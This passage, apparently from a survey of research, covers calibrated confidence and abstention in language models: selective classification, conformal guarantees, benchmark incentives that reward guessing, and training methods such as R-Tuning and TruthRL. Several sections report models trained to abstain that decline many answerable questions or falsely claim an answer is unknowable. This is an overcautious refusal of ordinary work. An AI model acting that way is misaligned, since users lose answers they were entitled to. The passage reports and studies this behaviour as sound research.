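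On mathematics problems like those in training, the smaller model's late confidence had an ECE of 2.8% and an AUROC of 0.806 with CALIBER, compared with 9.2% and 0.753 with RLCR under the same conditions. For the larger model, the two methods were nearly equal. These figures are somewhat optimistic for every method because Finlay and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same problems as the final test. On new tasks, CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR in all six comparisons. Swapping the early and late targets made ECE worse on every new task, which is evidence that matching each confidence to its own target helps.

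In the same comparison, a method where the model states its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 2.3% on the larger model but an AUROC of 0.508. Like system A, it gave almost the same confidence every time.

### General difficulty or the model's own success?

The reward depends on whether the model's own answer is right, but a model can earn much of it just by recognising hard questions. CALIBER's two confidences help to distinguish this ability from judging whether a particular answer is right. The table gives the larger model's average confidence separately for its right and wrong answers. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

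| Questions | Accuracy | Before reasoning: right | Before reasoning: wrong | After reasoning: right | After reasoning: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (trained) | 81.7% | 94% | 91% | 87% | 65% |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 89% | 89% | 65% | 50% |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 90% | 89% | 80% | 53% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 88% | 88% | 53% | 44% |

Before reasoning, the larger model was about 88% confident on SimpleQA, where it got only one answer in twenty right, so it had hardly learned to judge a question's difficulty in advance. Finlay and colleagues suggest that early confidence may help CALIBER on new tasks by capturing how solvable a question is, but the larger model's results don't support this. The smaller model's early confidence did vary, from about 75% on mathematics to 37% on SimpleQA, perhaps because its first training stage was longer.

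Confidence stated after reasoning was clearly higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but those were mostly answers to different questions, so the gap could reflect the question rather than the answer. Damani and colleagues have better evidence that confidence also depends on the answer. They sampled many responses to each question and weighted each response's vote by its stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. If confidence depended only on the question, all votes on a question would have the same weight and the two methods would give the same result.

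The learned confidence is still not fully consistent. When only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences for the different answers should add up to at most 100%. The RLCR model's confidences added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but to more than 100% on new tasks.

### New kinds of question and the cost in accuracy

RLCR's ECE averaged 21% on new tasks, but it was 6% on TriviaQA, 34% on SimpleQA and 30% on CommonsenseQA, a set of easy multiple-choice questions. The model got 12% of the SimpleQA questions and 91% of the CommonsenseQA questions right. If it was overconfident throughout on SimpleQA and underconfident throughout on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Its confidence would then be 15 points higher on the easier questions, where its accuracy was 79 points higher. The correctness-trained model had a better ECE on CommonsenseQA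 (9%), but only because it is always 85% to 100% confident and these questions are easy.

In theory RLCR does not reduce accuracy, and in most tests the difference was within about two points either way. But in Finlay and colleagues' comparison, the larger model's accuracy on GPQA was 42.8% with RLCR, 58.0% with CALIBER and 59.9% with training for correctness only. Damani and colleagues also tried a short round of supervised training before RLCR on mathematics, and accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the supervised training. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

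All these methods need answers that a program can check, and any error in checking affects the confidence. If a checker rejects one in ten right answers, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 90% chance of being right is 81%. Damani and colleagues found that such errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. In one of their HotpotQA examples, the model says that an actor was French, with 40% confidence. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so an exact-match check marks the model's answer wrong.

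Tan and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover partly correct answers. They also leave open what a model should do when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The model could answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with near-zero confidence.

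## When should a system decline to answer?

Whether a system should give an answer that is 60% likely to be right depends on how much worse a mistake is than no answer. C. K. Chow worked out the rule for this decision in a 1957 paper on character recognition and returned to it in 1970. In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) call the 1957 paper perhaps the earliest to base the decision on how bad each outcome would be.

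Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-c$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c$$

which is above zero when $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c=3$, the system should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With $c=1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $c=9$ it is 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. Chow's own version counts costs instead of points. A mistake costs 1, a rejection costs $\gamma$, and the system answers if $1-p \le \gamma$. This is the same rule with $\gamma = 1/(1+c)$.

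The rule requires the true probability that an answer is correct. If a model's confidence is 90% but it is right only 60% of the time, it will answer at $c=3$ and lose 0.6 points per question on average. The penalty can also be hard to choose. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of setting a numerical penalty for an autopilot handing control back to the driver. They prefer to start from an acceptable error rate.

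### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions with confidences of 97%, 94%, 92%, 85%, 70%, 65%, 60%, 45%, 35% and 20%, and gets the ones at 70%, 45%, 35% and 20% wrong. The table shows coverage and selective risk at four confidence thresholds.

| Answers only above | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, $c=0$ | Score, $c=1$ | Score, $c=3$ |
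|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 40% | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| 40% | 80% | 25% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 70% | 14% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 75% | 40% | 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Chow's thresholds of 50% for $c=1$ and 75% for $c=3$ give the best scores in their columns. A risk–coverage curve plots the selective risk at every possible coverage. The risk usually falls as the system answers fewer questions, but not always. If this model gave only its five most confident answers, one would be wrong, so the risk would be 20%, higher than with seven answers.

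*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to pick a point on the curve. One can set the highest acceptable risk and answer as many questions as possible, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize risk. A hospital whose doctors can recheck only a fifth of all scans has to use the second method, with coverage of at least 80%.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

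A threshold that gave no errors on ten questions may just have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for luck as follows:

1. Take a trained classifier, $m$ labelled examples that it has not seen, a target error rate $r^*$ and a small acceptable chance of failure $\delta$.
2. Sort the examples by confidence, such as the largest softmax probability.
3. Try a threshold. If the classifier makes $e$ mistakes on the $n$ examples above it, solve

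$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

   for $b$, the true error rate at which so few mistakes would have a probability of only $\delta/k$. Here $k$ is the number of thresholds one will try, about $\log_2 m$.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold. Otherwise try a higher one.

With 5,000 examples and $\delta = 0.001$, $k$ is 13. Even 1,000 accepted answers with no mistakes then guarantee only that the error rate is below 0.94%.

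Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 6.5%. For a target of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of new test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. Test error stayed below the target every time, but the published bounds look too tight. For the 1% target, the network made about 31 mistakes on about 3,900 accepted held-out images. With those counts, the equation gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%.

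The procedure uses only the order of the confidence scores, so they needn't be calibrated. A poor score lowers coverage without invalidating the guarantee. When the network answered on 60% of ImageNet images, its error rate on those images was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with a score based on dropout.

The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples and all later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. A new camera or a new group of users can break this assumption, and the procedure would not detect it.

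### When the questions change

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a language model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other question sets. Accuracy was 81% on SQuAD and between 18% and 48% on the others. When the model's top probability was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A probability threshold chosen on SQuAD would therefore let through far too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

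To fix this, they trained a small separate classifier, which they call a calibrator, to predict whether the model's answer is right. It uses the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. The training data were 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from a dataset not used in the test. The table shows the share of questions the system could answer at two levels of accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of datasets.

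| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with the model also trained on the third dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

As with outlier exposure, examples of one kind of unfamiliar data helped with another kind, most of all when the two were similar. But the calibrator learned to predict mistakes rather than unfamiliarity. The model got over 40% of the questions right on four of the five unfamiliar datasets, so refusing every unfamiliar question would have lost many correct answers.

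The calibrator's advantage nearly disappeared when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from elsewhere. The top probability ranks answers reasonably well within one source, but the same probability corresponds to different accuracy on different sources. The thresholds behind the coverage figures were chosen using the test answers, so the figures show how well each score ranks answers, not whether a developer could have set a threshold in advance that achieved 80% accuracy.

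Recognising questions that the passage doesn't answer turned out to be a separate skill. Kamath and colleagues treated low confidence as a sign that a question had no answer and scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the more common verdict.

### What conformal methods promise

Conformal methods give a different guarantee, and they suit generated text because they need only a confidence score for each answer and a label for whether it was right, not access to the model's workings. Some versions return a set of sampled answers that probably includes a correct one, and others delete doubtful claims from a long answer.

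For abstention, one takes $n$ held-out questions and raises the threshold until the number $W$ of wrong answers that the system still gives satisfies

$$\frac{W+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 held-out questions and $\alpha = 5\%$, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers. Counting the next question as a possible error brings the total to 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The probability that the system will answer the next question wrongly is then at most 5%. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question and the held-out ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, but a shift like the one from SQuAD to trivia still violates it.

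The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that this differs from the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers given. If a system answers 20% of questions and 5% of all questions get a wrong answer, a quarter of its answers are wrong. The method controls the share of all questions because that share cannot increase as the threshold rises, whereas selective risk can, as it did in the ten-question example.

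The guarantee is also an average over subjects. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are about geography and 100 about medicine, and the system gives 9 wrong answers on geography and 40 on medicine. The overall error rate is 4.9%, within the limit, but someone asking about medicine has a 40% chance of a wrong answer. The proof assumes the new question is drawn at random from the whole pool, which is no longer true once we know it is medical. A separate threshold for each subject would help if someone has listed the subjects beforehand and labelled enough questions in each. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee is also an average over subjects. For free text, both guarantees also depend on the grader, and they don't cover wrong answers that it marks as correct.

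### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

Most benchmarks for language models set the penalty $c$ to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this helps explain why models still invent facts after post-training. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew it. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which scores zero. Abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

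Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with made-up details. Developers use such scores to help choose training data, methods and finished models. The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, where OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered over three quarters of the questions wrongly, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

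Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, for example that a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" earns 0. Giving 75% credit for abstaining is equivalent. They would add such instructions to the main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards. A good model would then abstain exactly when its chance of being right is below the stated threshold, a property they call behavioral calibration. Evaluators can test for it by comparing how often the model is right and wrong at several thresholds, without asking the model to report its confidence.

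They tested the incentives on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table compares results with and without this safeguard when the question mentions no penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
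|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check lowers every model's score when the measure is accuracy. When the question states a penalty of 1, the check raises every model's score, taking Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. The check also helps when the penalty is applied but the question doesn't mention it, raising Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. The penalty itself therefore reverses the incentive, while stating it makes it fair to test the same model at several penalties.

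Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps when the stated penalty is zero, but in that case they used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

### Objections and replies

People rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be, and Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty for errors are closer to real use. Such tests could also measure whether a model, without being told, treats a mistake about an elevator's load limit as worse than one about an acronym. A model could learn to abstain when a penalty is stated but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. They argue, however, that developers would never agree on hidden penalties, whereas a stated penalty is fair even if it is arbitrary. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) adds that training with a fixed penalty builds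 in one attitude to risk, which users can't change later. However, an earlier attempt to train with stated targets failed to produce distinct behaviour for different targets.

Sorting every response into right, wrong or abstained is also crude, because it ignores hedged answers, requests for clarification and the difference between small and serious errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is at least better than sorting responses only into right and wrong.

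Even with search and better models, a system will sometimes need to abstain, because some questions have no findable answer. Accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when a search fails.

It is unclear how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a second pressure. Human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers, and reward models trained on their choices learn to favor them too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites a similar diagnosis, that preference training rewards fluent assertion over well-founded claims. Changing the benchmarks would not remove this pressure. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores would lead a developer to reject a useful safeguard, but nobody has yet shown that models guess less once the leaderboards change.

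### Judging answers and abstentions together

Researchers often report accuracy for the answers and AUROC or ECE for the confidence, but these metrics can't determine which of two systems is more useful. Suppose a narrow system answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and assigns 100% confidence to those answers and 0% to the rest. A broad system answers 90 correctly but assigns 90% confidence to every answer.

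| | Narrow system | Broad system |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.09 |
| Score at $c=1$ | 50 | 80 |
| Score at $c=3$ | 50 | 60 |
| Score at $c=9$ | 50 | 0 |

The narrow system's confidence is perfect by every measure, yet the broad system is more useful whenever the penalty $c$ for a mistake is less than 4 points. The broad system would rank higher on accuracy alone even at $c=9$, where its penalties cancel out the points it earns for correct answers.

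The area under the risk–coverage curve combines accuracy and ranking in one number. Averaging the risk over the ten coverage levels gives 0.149 for the ten-question example, and a perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.113. Estienne and colleagues object that inflating all the confidences without changing their order leaves this area unchanged. A user who accepts any answer above 75% confidence would then accept answers that deserve 60%.

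They return to Chow's costs instead. At a rejection cost of $\gamma$, a system with coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ has an average cost of $R\phi + \gamma(1-\phi)$. Because $\gamma$ differs between users, they average over all its values. A system with confidence $q$ should abstain whenever $\gamma < 1-q$. With equal weight on every $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, and a factor of 2 that sets the cost at zero confidence to 1, the result for one answer is

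$$2\int_0^1 \text{cost}_\gamma \, d\gamma = \begin{cases}(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 1+q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Averaged over many answers, this is the error rate plus the Brier score, and it equals 1 minus the reward that RLCR uses in training. The narrow system gets 0.50 and the broad one gets 0.19 (lower is better). When accepting a wrong answer would be very harmful, Estienne and colleagues recommend a version that gives more weight to small rejection costs, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

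Terven and colleagues report the score at a stated threshold together with coverage and selective risk. They trained a separate selector to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release and compared it with a filter based on the model's own P(True). On TriviaQA, with results pooled over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector had higher coverage than the filter (30.9% versus 20.2%) and a lower error rate among answers (14.5% versus 23.0%). They then applied both, without refitting, to NQ-Open, another factual question set. The selector again scored higher than the filter, but its score was below zero, so a system that declined every question would have done better.

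## Can language models be trained to say they do not know?

A selector like the one built by Terven and colleagues withholds an answer after the model has written it. The alternative is to train the model itself to write "I don't know". Researchers have done this with labelled examples and with rewards. Both methods make models decline more often, but it is much harder to make them decline the right questions.

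### Different reasons to decline

A good answer can be out of reach for several reasons, and they call for different replies.

| Reason | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Where was Blaine Willenborg born? | "I don't know", or a search |
| Nobody knows the answer | What did Cleopatra dream the night before she died? | There is no record of it |
| The premise is false | Why can mice catch cats? | They can't |
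| Context is missing | My dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should I give her? | How much does she weigh? |

More training data could supply Willenborg's birthplace, Miami, but no amount of knowledge would make the other three questions answerable as written. They are also harder to detect from a model's confidence, because a model may assign high confidence to an answer that accepts the false premise. Success with one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of success with the others.

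### Tuning on the model's own mistakes

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model the right answer to every training question, even when the model doesn't know the fact. This can teach it to guess. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used the model's mistakes to find out where its knowledge ends:

1. Ask the pretrained model every training question once and compare its answers with the reference answers.
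2. Write out each question with its reference answer, followed by a line that asks whether the model is sure.
3. Complete that line with "I am sure" if the model was right in step 1, and with "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on these texts in the usual way.

The model is thus still trained on the right answers to the questions it got wrong. A variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces those answers with an expression of uncertainty. Later studies often use the name "R-Tuning" for this second kind of training. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, applies it to models that look up documents, with "I don't know" as the target answer.

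The variant made LLaMA-13B, an early open model, much more cautious. On factual questions from the ParaRel dataset, it answered 44% and got 87% of those right, while a copy with ordinary fine-tuning answered everything and got 67% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 33% to 6%, but right answers also fell, from 67% to 38%. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one and an unanswered question scores zero, both copies average about 0.33 points per question. The cautious copy scores higher only if a wrong answer loses more than one point. On exam questions from MMLU, the smaller LLaMA-7B answered only 10% and got more than half of those wrong.

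After R-Tuning-R, LLaMA-13B also declined over 99% of questions with false premises or invented concepts, such as the lifespan of a nonexistent animal called the Leogoteo. After ordinary fine-tuning, it declined only 2% to 12% of them. Zhang and colleagues call the ability to decline a "meta-skill" that generalises across tasks. But some of this success may reflect a general reluctance to answer, since these test sets had no answerable questions, and the R-Tuning-R model also declined 70% of ParaRel questions about subjects outside its training data, all of which had answers.

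The model can also learn to say that it does not know without learning when to say so. When Zhang and colleagues asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, their model replied that it was "impossible to know". He died in Paris. The reply would suit the question about Cleopatra's dream, but here the model did not know the answer and falsely claimed that nobody could.

### Whose ignorance do the labels describe?

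Like outlier exposure, R-Tuning trains a model to express uncertainty using examples where it should be uncertain. R-Tuning's labels are specific to one model, because they depend on what that model knows. Outliers chosen for one CIFAR-10 classifier, by contrast, can be reused for any other, because an image of a teapot is outside the ten classes whatever the network has learned.

Suppose that of 100 questions, model A can answer 60, model B can answer 50, and both can answer 40. If developers train B on labels that mark which questions A can answer, B learns to call itself unsure about 10 questions it can answer and sure about 20 it can't. Labels based on what B itself can answer can also go out of date when developers train it further.

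Testing a model once on each question is also noisy, because if the model gets a question right half the time, the question's label depends on chance. Another version of R-Tuning samples ten answers to each question and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This version generally ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original did.

It is unclear how much this training teaches a model about its own knowledge. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained the open model OLMo 3 7B to abstain when its estimated chance of being right was low. It chose which questions to answer no better than a copy trained on another model's labels, so it had probably learned which questions are hard for models in general. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with its own labels than with another model's, but Moon trained it only once.

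### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can train a model to abstain without a list of what it knows, using separate rewards for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. These rewards determine how likely an answer must be to be right for answering to earn more on average than abstaining. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, that threshold is 50%. Either raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 or lowering the reward for a wrong answer to −3 moves it to 75%. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging such rewards over many thresholds gives a reward for stated confidence that never favours deliberate mistakes, so training a model to abstain is closely related to training it to state its confidence.

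In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained with GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same question. If one of eight responses is right, three are wrong and four abstain, the average is −0.25, so training makes abstaining more likely. If three are right, one is wrong and four abstain, the average is +0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. Training therefore discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues say it does so whenever at least one response in the group is right.

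The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The two-way reward gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. R-Tuning here is the replacement version, and it relabels a question only if all 256 attempts fail.

| Training | No documents: right | No documents: wrong | No documents: declined | With documents: right | With documents: wrong | With documents: declined |
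|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward eliminated abstention. Without documents, R-Tuning and the three-way reward led the model to decline about equally often, but the three-way reward produced many more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Compared with the two-way reward, it reduced right answers by 6 to 8 percentage points and wrong answers by 29 to 43 points. That is a good trade unless the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a quarter of the credit for a right one.

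The three-way reward worked better on some datasets than on others. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four, the model without documents got 8.2% of the questions right and 16.0% wrong, so it would have scored higher by declining them all.

Models trained to abstain also decline some questions they could answer. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a Llama 3 8B model had abstained and sampled more responses. When the model attempted an answer, its accuracy was often low, but it was above 50% on some questions and close to 100% on a few. *CalibraRL* therefore adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how many of the other responses in the group are right or wrong. The reward is about 0.47 after four wrong attempts and no right ones, and about −0.47 after four right attempts and no wrong ones. With a fixed reward, GRPO already encourages abstaining in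 the first case and discourages it in the second, so the adjustment mostly changes how strongly it does so.

As with rarely stated confidence values, training can't reinforce abstention that never occurs. Terven and colleagues show that if a model never abstains in its sampled responses to a question, changing the threshold in their reward shifts the rewards for all the responses by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

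### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

The experiments with rewards used questions that have answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without definite answers, drawn from 20 datasets. The questions included the last three kinds in the first table, matters of opinion, and ones whose answers had changed since the model's training. The researchers made questions with missing context by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

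A response counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was wrong with the question. The main measure was recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set with missing context. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall, so size alone didn't help.

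Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics and science, often because they invented information missing from the question. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but the share of unanswerable problems on which it abstained stayed flat or fell. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

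The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal states that reflect whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't. Part of the problem may therefore be that doubt does not carry over into the reply.

Tülu 3 is a family of open models with a published version for each stage of post-training, so researchers can see which stages make abstention worse. Supervised and preference training mostly improved abstention, though supervised training made it sharply worse on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite, correct answers biases models towards giving a definite answer, which would be expected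 if the training included few or no unanswerable problems.

A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without causing many more needless abstentions. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants. The finding about reasoning also comes mainly from two pairs of models.

### Do models obey a stated threshold?

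Kalai and colleagues proposed that test questions should state the penalty for mistakes. Moon tested whether open models respond to a stated penalty, using 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a threshold below which the model should abstain, and half the prompts also included an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often models abstained on the same 500 factual questions. Moon tested two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, separately.

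| Models | No added line: no threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% | Added line: no threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

The added line had an enormous effect, but changing the threshold made almost no difference. Without the line, the 12 versions abstained slightly less at 90% than at 50%, although a model that followed the rule would never abstain less at a higher threshold. On average, a version was inconsistent on 13.5% of the questions, declining to answer at one of the five thresholds but answering at a higher one.

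With the added line, a model that almost always abstained could be following instructions if it considered almost every answer less than 50% likely to be right. But that would be far too pessimistic. A filter based on the models' own P(True), recalibrated on the same questions, would have kept the answers to 46% of them at the 50% threshold, and 71% of those answers would have been right.

Moon then told each model how likely its answer was to be right, so the model no longer had to judge this itself. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but how often it abstained on real questions hardly changed with the threshold, so being able to apply the rule to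 a stated probability isn't enough.

Training helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, although the lower threshold should have led it to answer more. Training with four thresholds corrected this, and the model answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

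Neither version was robust to a change in the prompt's wording. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, both went from answering 5% or less of the questions at the 75% threshold to about 93%. The training had made abstention depend on the form of the prompt as much as on the chance of being wrong.

Larger models may do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a system that always abstains.

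### A policy inside the model or a filter outside it

Terven and colleagues tried both approaches on Qwen3-14B. They trained it to answer or abstain in 12 reinforcement learning runs, three for each of four variants, with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in the prompt. They also trained the separate selector on 8,000 of the original model's answers. The tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%. At a threshold of $\tau$, a right answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$ and an abstention 0. The table gives averages over both test thresholds. It includes the highest-scoring reinforcement learning variant and a control whose penalty ignored the threshold in the prompt.

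| Method | TriviaQA: score | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Same, with a fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
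| Filter on P(True) | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more selective than the prompt alone did, but it didn't teach the model to follow the threshold. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points, about the same as in the control (2.2 points). For the selector, the share fell from 41% to 21%. The benefit of a threshold-dependent reward also varied between runs (+0.051, +0.075 and −0.019).

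The comparison isn't quite fair to reinforcement learning, which used 504 questions while the selector used 2,000. Grading by exact match may also have distorted both results. In a check of 150 responses, chosen to cover different kinds of case, 40 were correct but had been marked wrong by the program. Wei and colleagues got much better results with a different training set-up that used a language model as the grader.

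Neither approach transferred well to NQ-Open. Terven and colleagues had fitted the selector's probabilities on TriviaQA, and they were too high on NQ-Open, although the selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of the answers it released were right. Moon had the same problem with a P(True) filter fitted on TriviaQA and used on PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At a threshold of 75%, the filter scored lower than declining every question would have. When fitted on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, it erred only by being too cautious.

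For short factual questions, the evidence favours a filter. An operator can change its threshold without retraining the model, and a higher threshold can never make it release more answers. But it needs an extra run for each answer and some labelled examples of the kind of question it will be used on. At the 75% threshold, Moon's filter for OLMo 3 scored below zero with 100 labelled questions and above zero with 200.

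A filter can only release or withhold what the model has written. The model itself has to ask for a missing detail, such as how much the dog weighs, or correct a false premise, such as that mice catch cats. When the model simply doesn't know a fact, the original form of R-Tuning offers a compromise. The model gives its answer first and then a probability that it is sure, so someone outside the model can still decide how high that probability must be to accept the answer.

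## Does calibrated confidence show that a model knows what it knows?

A filter that withholds doubtful answers needs only a useful confidence score, wherever the score comes from. Kadavath and colleagues make the stronger claim that if a model's answers to questions like "do you know the answer to X?" are calibrated, the model must know something about what it knows.

The argument is strongest when confidence varies. Suppose a model assigns its answers a 90% chance of being correct on some questions and a 20% chance on others, and 90% of the first group and 20% of the second turn out to be correct. Something in the model must distinguish the two groups, so its confidence can't just be a habitual way of phrasing answers.

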